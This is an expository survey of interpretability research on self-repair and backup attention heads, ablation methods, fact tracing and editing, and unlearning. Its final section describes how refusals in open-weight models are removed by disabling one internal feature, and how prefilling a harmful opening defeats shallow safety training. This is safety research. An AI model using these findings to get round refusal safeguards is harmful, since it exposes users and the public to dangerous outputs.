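Here q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is missing, and b is defined the same way for the backup. The formula does not include the irrelevant head.

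While the primary set is present, q is 1 and the margin is 3 whatever the value of b. Removing the backup or slightly altering its activation therefore has no effect on the margin, and the same is true of the irrelevant head. If the two heads also have the same activation, no score based only on a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect can distinguish them. When the primary set is missing, the margin becomes 3b, so removing the backup reduces it to zero, while removing the irrelevant head still has no effect.

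The proof does not rule out every method of finding backups in an intact model. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads in GPT-2 small quite well by how closely their output strength rose and fell with that of the name movers. This works because it compares heads with one another instead of scoring each one separately. Real backups may also be only partly dormant, as the eight in GPT-2 small are.

### Testing the method

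Gong and colleagues tested whether their scores ranked the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. They report the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a head randomly chosen from the other 133, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Score | When measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of removing the head | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact model | 0.665 |
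| Effect of removing the head | Name movers missing | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect of removing the head | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement came from comparing the model with and without the name movers. The best gradient-based score also rose to 0.938 when Gong and colleagues took the difference between its values in the two cases. Even so, only four of the eight heads with the highest co-ablation scores were known backups, so the method produces a good shortlist but not a definitive one.

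This test may favor conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything, made up of five heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy names but contribute little in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, while the effect of removing each head from the intact model scored 0.444. The second method was almost bound to do badly, however, because the heads were chosen for their small contributions, and removing such heads is likely to have little effect.

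They also checked whether removing any three heads would expose the same backups. From 5,000 random groups of three, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and size of the change to the output. When they used these groups as the primary set, the method scored only about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. This is strong evidence that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

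To test whether the heads they found carry out the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their intact outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight known backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, though this effect varied widely.

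The evidence is weaker for other behaviors and models. Gong and colleagues ran 12 tests covering four kinds of primary head, including the name movers, and compared each head's score with how much repair it did. The correlation was positive in 11 of the tests, but its average was only 0.12.

They then studied eight other models, with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. In each one they removed four induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, along with ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. In all eight models, this did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the same induction heads and ten random heads. But the gradient-based score that had done best in the intact GPT-2 small chose heads just as well. Averaged across model families, its choices did 6.9 times as much damage as random ones, compared with 6.7 times for conditional co-ablation. Removing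 the chosen heads may also do a lot of damage because some of them are important without being backups, so this test doesn't establish that conditional co-ablation finds backups in other models.

### Searching for joint removals

If no single removal stops a behavior, stopping it requires removing at least two parts. The only way to find the smallest number that works is to test removing several parts at once. Even in GPT-2 small, such a search can cover only a tiny share of the roughly 9 quadrillion possible groups of eleven attention heads.

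The choice of search can change the result, as Wang and colleagues found when they tested whether their 26 heads fully accounted for the task. If they did, removing a group of these heads should leave the same margin whether or not the rest of the model is working. The account seemed complete when they removed random groups, or all the heads of one kind. They then built groups one head at a time, choosing each head to make the difference between the two margins as large as possible. In the groups this search found, the margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the intact model's margin. These groups mixed heads of several kinds, so choosing groups by the heads' known roles would probably have missed them.

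Other experiments have found that removing components one at a time can greatly underestimate the damage from removing them together. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) studied transformers that reverse or sort sequences. Removing a group of early components together did 14 times as much damage as predicted from removing each one individually.

A behavior can survive the removal of any one part even if no part acts as a backup. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model already knows. Removing 21 heads together from Qwen-VL 7B changed some of its answers, and 85.5 percent of those answers did not change when any one head was removed alone. But individual removals lowered the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7. The heads made separate contributions that added up, so an experimenter could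 detect them one at a time by recording the margin.

Compensation can also run out as more parts are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, one after another, from Pythia-410M, a small language model. With each removal, other heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less, and by the tenth they had almost no suppression left to reduce. An experimenter who stopped after the first few removals would therefore have seen a model with more capacity to compensate than it had at the end.

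Restoring disrupted parts one at a time can reveal some alternative paths without testing combinations. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers two paths that each suffice to produce an answer. Disrupting either path alone has no effect, because the other still works. But if an experimenter disrupts both and then restores either one, the answer comes back, so testing each path this way identifies both. When an answer needs both paths, restoring only one does nothing, so the procedure misses paths that disruption would find. It may also miss a backup that is dormant in the intact model, because restoring its dormant activation may not bring the answer back.

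*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared disrupting attention heads with restoring them on the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 medium, the two methods' rankings of the heads had a correlation of only 0.15. In GPT-2 small, heads that detect repeated names seemed to have almost no effect when restored alone, because they depend on other heads being active.

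They also found that removing more parts does not always do more damage. Replacing the outputs of the 26 task heads in GPT-2 small with outputs from sentences about unrelated people lowered the margin by about 4.7. Doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. Presumably, some of the other heads raise the score of the wrong name when the 26 are not working properly. As with the Sprague effect in animals, a further removal can partly undo the harm from an earlier one. A search that only adds parts to the most damaging group found so far can therefore miss a more damaging one.

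The count also depends on whether the unit removed is a head or a whole attention layer. The three name movers and eight backups are all in the last three of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, so taking them all out requires removing eleven heads or only three attention layers. Removing the layers would also take out 25 other heads, so the damage might come from losing those instead.

As with altered pixels, the smallest break found is only an upper limit on the true minimum until researchers have ruled out every smaller one. Qin and colleagues' tests on four critical neurons showed that none of the four could be left out, but did not rule out a smaller group elsewhere in the model. If researchers test only single removals for one behavior and groups of ten for another, the smallest breaks they find may differ only because the searches did.

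## Why compensation happens and how it changes with model size

Many language models train with all their parts in place, so training doesn't directly reward them for coping with the loss of one. Researchers have still found several mechanisms that offset damage, and most seem to be side effects of how the intact model works. When removing a part does little harm, it matters which mechanism is responsible, because another part may have taken over or the removed part may never have added much on balance.

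Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation in ordinary text rather than in one narrow task. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text. In several model families, later parts of the model compensated on average for some of the loss of many late-layer heads. But the repair varied greatly from token to token, and for some heads, the size of the direct contribution hardly predicted how much was lost when the head's output was replaced.

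### Rescaling by the final normalization

Before a model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides that vector by a factor proportional to its length. Removing an attention head usually shortens the vector, because the head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest. The model then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that remains.

Let S be this factor in the intact model and S′ the factor after the removal. If the right token's logit is L, the head's direct contribution to it is d, and no other part responds, the logit changes by

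(S/S′ − 1)L − (S/S′)d

Suppose L is 15, d is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Shortening the vector by 2 percent offsets more than half of the loss.

This kind of repair can't restore the right answer, however, because it multiplies all the logits by nearly the same factor. Suppose the head doesn't affect the strongest rival's logit. Without rescaling, removing the head would leave the right token at 14.5 and the rival at 14.8. With rescaling, they end up at 14.79 and 15.10. The right token has regained most of the logit it lost, but the model still outputs the rival.

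Across many layers, rescaling made up for about 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because the ratio was often extreme and they had to cap it between 0 and 100 percent.

The size of the effect also depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2 percent of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most. Resample ablation shortened the vector on 91 percent of these tokens, mean ablation on 99 percent, and zero ablation on all. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. No later layer could have responded, so the rise must have come from normalization.

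### Parts that normally oppose a signal

Suppose an early part of a model adds x to the right token's logit, and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net increase of 0.3x. If an experimenter removes the early part, the later part stops subtracting. The logit falls by only 0.3x, although the early part's direct effect was x. The difference, 0.7x, is the repair by the usual definition. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

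"Repair" is a misleading word for this compensation. The early part never raised the final logit by more than 0.3x, and the ablation measured that correctly. An experimenter who took the direct effect, x, as the part's true importance would overestimate it.

Rushing and Nanda traced much of this compensation to small numbers of neurons in the last feed-forward layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, they removed one head and looked at the tokens where it contributed most. On more than 40 percent of these tokens, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution. The neurons responsible varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some adding to the repair and others reducing it, so the few most helpful neurons can together contribute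 more than the total repair.

Attention heads can oppose a signal too. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, heads that lower the correct name's score in sentences about two people. Given "All's fair in love and", early parts of the model predict "love" again because it has already appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression, it kept 77 percent of its effect on ordinary text.

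Copy suppression explains why the head works against the right answer in a sentence about Mary and John. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head suppresses it. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker and the head suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads supplied 39 percent of the compensation from later heads. If their share was similar in Gong and colleagues' tests, they would account for about three quarters of the compensation that did not come from the eight known backups.

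When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backups attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress the name less and the backups copy it more, and both changes help the right answer.

It isn't clear why models learn to suppress their own predictions. McDougall and colleagues suggest that early heads may copy words too readily, and that later heads learn to suppress this copying. They also point out that extra confidence lowers a model's loss only slightly when it is already nearly certain and right, but raises the loss a lot when it is wrong. Under either explanation, compensation would be a by-product of learning to make better ordinary predictions.

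### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed that any ablation is a dose of interference, of a size that experimenters usually don't know. They asked four models with seven to nine billion weights whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. Each model had one or two especially important neurons, which they call the core. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement cut the model's average margin for the right verdict by 53 to 57 percent.

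Let a be a core neuron's activation on the current statement and a′ its activation on the partner. If an experimenter sets the neuron to the value v, the dose is

λ = (2v − a − a′)/(a − a′)

The dose, λ, is 1 in the intact model, and lower values mean more interference. At 0, the neuron is halfway between its two normal values and no longer indicates whether the statement is true. At −1, it has the value it would normally have for the opposite statement.

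Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement, 2 on its false partner, and 4.5 on average over a set of statements.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |
| Average, 4.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Value from another true statement, 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Value from another false statement, 2 | −1 | 1 |

Zero ablation here makes the neuron indicate "false" more strongly than a real false statement would, instead of removing the signal. This reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens the correct signal on the false one. Resampling either changes nothing or reverses the signal, depending on which statement the experimenter draws.

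Mean ablation is close to neutral in this example, but it can be far from neutral in others. If the two activations were 4.1 and 3.9, setting the neuron to 4.5 would be a dose of 5, because the same small error is large compared with the difference between them. The most extreme dose Ahmad and colleagues found for mean ablation was 5.1. For the two main name movers in GPT-2 small, mean ablation gave a dose near 0 on average, but the dose fell outside the normal range of −1 to 1 on 8 percent of sentence pairs for one head and 40 percent for the other.

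Uncontrolled doses might explain some of the token-to-token variation that Rushing and Nanda found, since they used resample ablation on unrelated text. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this explanation on the earlier data.

The choice of ablation can also change which parts look important. Li and Janson used several ablation methods to rank the components of GPT-2 small by their importance on the sentences about two people. For the reference ranking, they replaced each component's output with the one it produces when the sentence has different names, which alters little except the relevant information. The ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of only 0.59 with this reference, compared with 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation and 0.91 for the least harmful constant.

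### How later parts respond to the dose

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later units contributed to the right verdict at different doses. A unit was either a neuron or a particular direction in a layer's or head's output. They found that its contribution approximately followed

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the effect of the core's signal on the unit's contribution. If γ is positive, the unit passes the signal on. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

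For one neuron in Mistral-7B, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. The neuron lowers the right verdict's margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core carries no signal, and it has almost no effect when the signal is reversed. It therefore lowers the margin both before and after ablation, but by less after. An experimenter who compared only the intact and ablated models would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and might wrongly conclude that it had switched on to repair the damage.

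Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole.

They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9 percent of a unit's range. This is good evidence that the units respond gradually rather than switching on at a threshold, but weaker evidence that the response follows a straight line. The new doses lay between the old ones, and joining neighboring measurements predicted the new contributions with about a quarter of the fitted lines' squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses leveled off and the lines no longer fit.

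Normalization accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent would suggest. The results are compatible because the experiments changed the models differently. Deleting a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping one normal activation for another doesn't necessarily do so.

The main experiment covered only one task, and its verdict was based on a single token. In a smaller test on GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of two name-mover heads and measured ten later heads. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. Earlier researchers had labeled five of the other six as backups.

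### Standing balance or recruited backups

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent repair is the release of a balance that already exists in the intact model. Gong and colleagues, who developed the search for backups described earlier, instead hold that removing the main heads activates dormant ones. The two accounts overlap more than this suggests, because a negative slope doesn't mean that a unit opposed the answer in the intact model. The fitted lines for three units in Mistral-7B illustrate this:

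| Unit | Own | γ | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution with no core signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron that opposes the verdict | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 |
| Neuron with almost no effect | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 |
| Attention direction that supports the verdict | 0.302 | −0.083 | 0.219 | 0.302 |

All three count as counterweights, but only the first was working against the verdict. The second has almost no effect in the intact model and starts to support the verdict when the signal disappears, as one would expect of a dormant backup.

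The simplified formula used earlier to explain Gong and colleagues' proof also produces a straight line. In that formula, the margin is 3 × [q + (1 − q)b], where q is the strength of the main heads' signal and b is 1 if the backup is present. If q can take values between 0 and 1, the backup contributes 3 − 3q, which is 0 when q is 1, 1.5 when q is 0.5, and 3 when q is 0. A linear response therefore rules out a sudden switch, but not a backup that contributes nothing in the intact model.

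The standing balance better explains the parts that clearly opposed the answer before the removal. These include the two negative name movers, the neurons that Rushing and Nanda found in late feed-forward layers, and the late layers in McGrath and colleagues' experiment that suppressed the leading token less after a removal. It also explains why compensation occurs in models that were never trained with parts missing.

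This explanation fits the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small less well. Gong and colleagues found that these heads together already supported the right name in the intact model, so when compensating they did more than stop opposing it.

Normalization doesn't explain the backups either. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalization factors at their intact values, the backups' effect still grew about 80 percent as much as before. Other heads' effects grew much less than before, so the method distinguished the backups from them better, and its score rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups' response also grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' view that compensation is gradual.

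An experiment on Pythia models suggests that backup heads and copy-suppression heads respond to different changes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* compares removing retrieval heads, which copy the right name to the output much as name movers do, with cutting only their direct connections to selected later heads. Cutting the connections was enough to make copy-suppression heads suppress the answer less. Backup heads responded to the full removal but hardly at all to the cut connections, so they were apparently reacting to wider changes in the model rather than to the missing signal.

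Rushing and Nanda suggest that such backups may exist because each layer refines a draft of the prediction in the residual stream. If an early head has already copied the right name, later heads don't need to. If the early head is missing, a later head with the same ability copies the name instead. In support of this, they fed the backups in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. But they also report, from informal observation, that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of some basic kinds of head, so the idea probably doesn't apply to everything a model does.

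*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) found a related tolerance for damaged inputs in small transformers trained only on clean number sequences, though handling an altered input is a different problem from handling a missing part of the model.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out the possibility that some parts respond only after an ablation. The evidence so far suggests that compensation involves a mixture of mechanisms and that most responses are gradual.

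### Repair in small and large models

A November 2026 study, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divides compensation into separate amounts and compares them across model sizes. It uses the same kind of sentence about two people. The harm, H, is the fall in the right name's margin over the other name:

H = D − R − B − N

The deficit, D, is the direct contribution that the damaged retrieval heads no longer make. R is how much less the copy-suppression heads suppress the answer, B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and N is the effect of the final normalization. For example, removing ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression (R) supplied 0.32 of this and the other heads and feed-forward layers (B) supplied 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalization (N).

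The main comparison covers six Pythia models, which were trained on the same data in the same order. Removing ten heads causes a larger initial deficit in some models than in others, so the researchers used removals of different sizes to estimate how much each model would repair from the same deficit of 0.5 logits. Pythia-410M repaired about 0.55 logits, leaving its margin slightly higher than before the removal. Pythia-12B repaired only about 0.12, leaving a deficit of 0.38.

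Much of the difference came from copy suppression. In the intact 410M model, the suppression heads lower the right name's margin by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of its final size. In the 12B model, they lower it by only 0.2 logits, so much less suppression can be lifted when the retrieval heads fail.

The researchers suggest that small models first overshoot and then correct the excess. In the four smaller models, the right name's margin over the other name peaks partway through the layers and then falls, whereas in the two largest it is highest at the end. This is only a hypothesis, because the overshoot disappears when the right name is compared with the average of all other tokens instead, and nobody has intervened in training to test whether overshooting causes suppression to develop.

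In a second test, the researchers chose the removals on one set of sentences and measured their effects on 2,000 new ones. They aimed for a larger deficit, about 0.86 logits.

| Model | Deficit | Less suppression | Other parts | Normalization | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
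| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models repaired all the damage, and the three larger ones repaired between a third and a half of it. This looks more like a sudden drop than a steady decline, but with only six models, each trained once, something other than size could be responsible. Among the smaller models, Pythia-410M relied mainly on reduced suppression, while the 1B and 1.4B models relied almost entirely on other parts.

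The larger models still had backups that protected the answer. When the researchers froze the 34 most helpful heads in Pythia-12B at their intact outputs, the harm rose by 0.30 logits. Yet the net response of all the remaining heads, except the suppression heads, had been only 0.07. Harmful responses elsewhere may have largely canceled the helpful ones, though the researchers did not test this.

"Brittle" here refers to the share of the damage that reaches the output, not to how easily the answer changes. The intact models' margins were about 4 to 5 logits, so losing 0.58 would leave most answers correct. Weaker repair also doesn't mean that a model's ability is computationally simpler. Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B both score the right name higher on at least 99 percent of sentences, with almost identical margins.

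### Damage from compression

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, and pruning removes weights or whole parts of the model. Both damage a model in ordinary use, so the researchers tested whether the ablation results also apply to compression.

Quantizing the weights of selected retrieval heads to 15 possible levels, roughly what four bits per weight allow, reduced the heads' contribution but did not stop them from working. In Pythia-410M, 55 percent of the lost contribution showed up as harm to the output, compared with 91 percent in Pythia-12B. In OPT, another family of models, the share rose from 41 percent in a model with 125 million weights to 98 percent in one with 6.7 billion. The trend in Pythia was uneven at intermediate sizes, and two of the models never reached the intended deficit of 0.5 logits.

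When ablation and quantization caused similar deficits, Pythia-410M repaired all the damage from ablation but less than half of the damage from quantization. How much it compensates therefore depends on the kind of damage as well as the amount, so a result from one kind of intervention may not hold for another.

To test pruning, the researchers removed half of the attention heads, sparing those that suppress copying. They searched up to 200,000 random selections for three "unlucky" ones that included as many of the ten most important retrieval heads as possible. With these selections, the remaining parts still repaired some of the damage in every model, but less in larger ones. With three more typical selections, average repair was close to zero and did not clearly vary with model size. This may be because pruning can remove the backups along with the heads they would replace.

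These tests link laboratory ablations to practical damage only indirectly. The researchers simulated quantization in otherwise full-precision models, limited it to retrieval heads, and protected the copy-suppression heads from both kinds of compression. Real compression usually affects the whole model, including the parts that would otherwise compensate. All the measurements come from one retrieval task, with sentences built from 30 templates, so they don't show that larger models repair less of the damage to other abilities.

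## Small edits to facts and to refusals

Researchers also make small edits to a language model to change one behavior and leave the rest alone, for example to correct a fact. A successful edit doesn't by itself show that the behavior was located in the edited part, just as breaking a behavior with a small change doesn't by itself show that the behavior is shallow. The edit would also have to fail elsewhere in the model, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

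### Tracing facts and editing them

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that estimates which parts of a model carry a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record its internal activations. In one example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability fell to 0.001.
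3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the recorded activations at one token and a few neighboring layers. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

If the copied activations raised the probability to 0.462, they would have restored half of what the noise removed.

The editing method ROME changes the down projection in one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Its designers picked the layer partly from average tracing results. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing and editing agree on individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J (six billion parameters, 28 layers) completes correctly and compared the success of an edit at each of several layers with the tracing result at that layer.

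Edits were not more successful at layers where tracing had shown a stronger effect on recall of the fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1 percent.

That last figure is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks. ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But because the edit works at almost every layer, its success at one layer doesn't show that the fact is stored there.

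Hase and colleagues also tested four editing methods on erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt. Across these tests, layer choice explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variation in editing success. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. On this view, tracing locates the layers where a model carries a fact, while a successful edit shows only that an experimenter can override the fact at the edited layer. The experiments covered short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge could behave differently.

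### Edits at random attention heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studies a case in which the evidence for a location at first seemed very good. Earlier researchers had trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B to judge from the head's activation whether an answer was true. They then added a fixed vector to the output of each of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, which made the model's own answers more truthful.

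Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared it with the same kind of edit at 16 random sets of 16 heads. Edits at the chosen heads worked far better, and edits at random heads often had no noticeable effect. Random changes of the same size are the usual control, so an experimenter could reasonably have stopped there.

The comparison was unfair, however, because the researchers calculated each head's vector from the same activations that its probe used, so a head with a poor probe also got a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best edit at each location. They scored the results on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. The best edit at the 16 chosen heads did about as well as training the output matrices of every attention layer. Edits at random sets of 16 heads often did just as well.

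Editing sixteen heads might give an experimenter too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also tried editing single heads, using 24 picked at random. Five of these edits controlled truthfulness just as well as the edit at the chosen heads, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, we can be 95 percent confident that between about 70 and 430 of the model's heads would work equally well.

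Later layers use whatever a head adds to the residual stream, so a trained edit can change behavior through almost any head. Removing a head gives the experimenter no such freedom. The more freedom an edit has, the less its success shows about the edited location. A fair comparison with a random control therefore requires as much searching for the control as for the edit.

These results come from one model and one set of 817 questions. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage at raising the probability of true answers in a multiple-choice test, so they may carry some information about truth. Wang and Veitch caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of localization either.

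### Models in which the location is known

Even if an edit can work in many places, its location might affect how long it lasts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes that edits should be more robust in the layers where a model looks up a fact than in the later layers that extract it for the answer. If an edit to the later layers leaves the fact in the residual stream, an attacker might find another way to extract it.

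Testing such ideas properly requires a model whose facts have a known location. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built such models by further training models with one billion and seven billion parameters on personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 percent of the weights available for this purpose. Training on a group's details could change only that group's weights.

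They then tried to make the models forget half of the groups, using three existing methods of unlearning (removing chosen information from a trained model). For comparison, they also tested a simple fourth method that was given the true locations of the information. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method suppressed the information almost as well as the fourth method.

Yet the best existing method had mostly changed the wrong weights. Boglioni and colleagues measured the probability that a random weight from the right set would show more sign of the edit than a random weight outside it. The probability was 0.515 for that method, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.915 for the method that was given the locations.

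When the researchers trained the models further on other people's details, fewer of the forgotten email addresses resurfaced after the well-aimed edits than after any of the others. For numerical details such as phone numbers, though, the best existing method held up just as well. The researchers had also forced these models to store the information in particular weights, and ordinary training may spread it more widely. Still, the answer's return after more training gave some evidence about whether an edit had hit the right weights, which the initial suppression had barely done.

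### What the removal of refusals supports

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and critics often call this training shallow. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports that disabling a single internal feature ends refusals in several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

This shows that refusal in those models is fragile, by the worst-case standard, to changes inside the network. Someone who can only type prompts can't make such a change directly. However, Coalson and Hong found that six kinds of adversarial prompt all tended to weaken the same feature.

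The result doesn't show that refusal is localized in that feature. Coalson and Hong cite several studies that found more than one feature involved. If refusal depends on several parts and stops when any one of them is lost, it resembles the ten-step chain described earlier. The result also doesn't show that refusal is computationally simple, because disabling the response to a dangerous request doesn't reveal how the model recognizes the danger.

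An edit that removes refusals but leaves other abilities intact supports the remaining meaning of "shallow", that refusal is added on top of abilities that don't depend on it. Removing a super weight instead causes a general collapse.

Even if a model's other abilities don't depend on refusal, refusal could still depend on them. A radio with a parental lock that recognizes children's voices would work perfectly with the lock disconnected, yet the lock might be more complicated than the radio. Any mechanism that withholds an ability, whether crude or sophisticated, should leave that ability intact when it fails. So when an edit removes refusal and leaves other abilities intact, that is good evidence that refusal is a separable layer, but almost no evidence about how elaborate the layer is.

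Measuring simplicity takes a different kind of experiment. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) examine the hypothesis that models learn nearly all their abilities in their main training and that later training merely brings them out. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and compare this with the shortest length possible when the program can use a trained model's weights. The difference is the information the model already contains about the task.

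Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, but any working program sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, could adapt large models to perform strongly on tasks in mathematics, translation and following instructions. A program that solved mathematics problems without such a model would presumably be very long, so a small addition to a model can bring out an elaborate ability.

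They did not test refusals. If a short program could add good refusals to a model, refusal would be simple relative to what the model has already learned, though perhaps not simple in itself. The size of the smallest change that removes refusals could not show this, because removing a behavior is a different task from building it.

### How far into a response safety training reaches

There is better evidence that some safety training is shallow in another sense. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how much safety training changes a model's predictions at each position in a response. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a prewritten harmful answer. At every token of the answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its base model.

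Their measure of the difference was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ ln(pₙ/qₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token i, and qᵢ is the probability that the base model gives it. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the safety-trained model gives 0.98 to the refusal token and 0.02 to the answer token, the divergence is about 0.6. The divergence is zero if both models give the same probabilities.

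In both model families tested, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than in later ones. The training had mainly changed how responses begin.

Training can make a model look safe in ordinary use by changing only the beginning of its answers. Suppose a base model has a 0.5 probability of producing the first token of a harmful answer and, after that token, a 0.2 probability of producing the rest. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.1. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely. Consistent with this, when Qi and colleagues started the base models' responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma.

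*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation. A base model already tends to continue refusing once a response has begun as a refusal. The later tokens therefore produce only small gradients during safety training, and the model mostly learns how to begin the response.

This evidence is more informative than a small intervention that breaks the behavior, because it measures the effect of the training directly. It also yields a prediction, which Qi and colleagues tested by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on examples in which a harmful answer starts and then turns into a refusal. The divergence at later positions rose. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases before this training and 2.8 percent after it. A measure of its general usefulness fell slightly,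 from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

More recent training methods also affect later parts of the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages instead of with a standard method raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that, for models that reason before answering, divergence is high throughout responses to safety-related prompts and low on general prompts. Shallowness in this sense results from particular training methods, and developers can change it.

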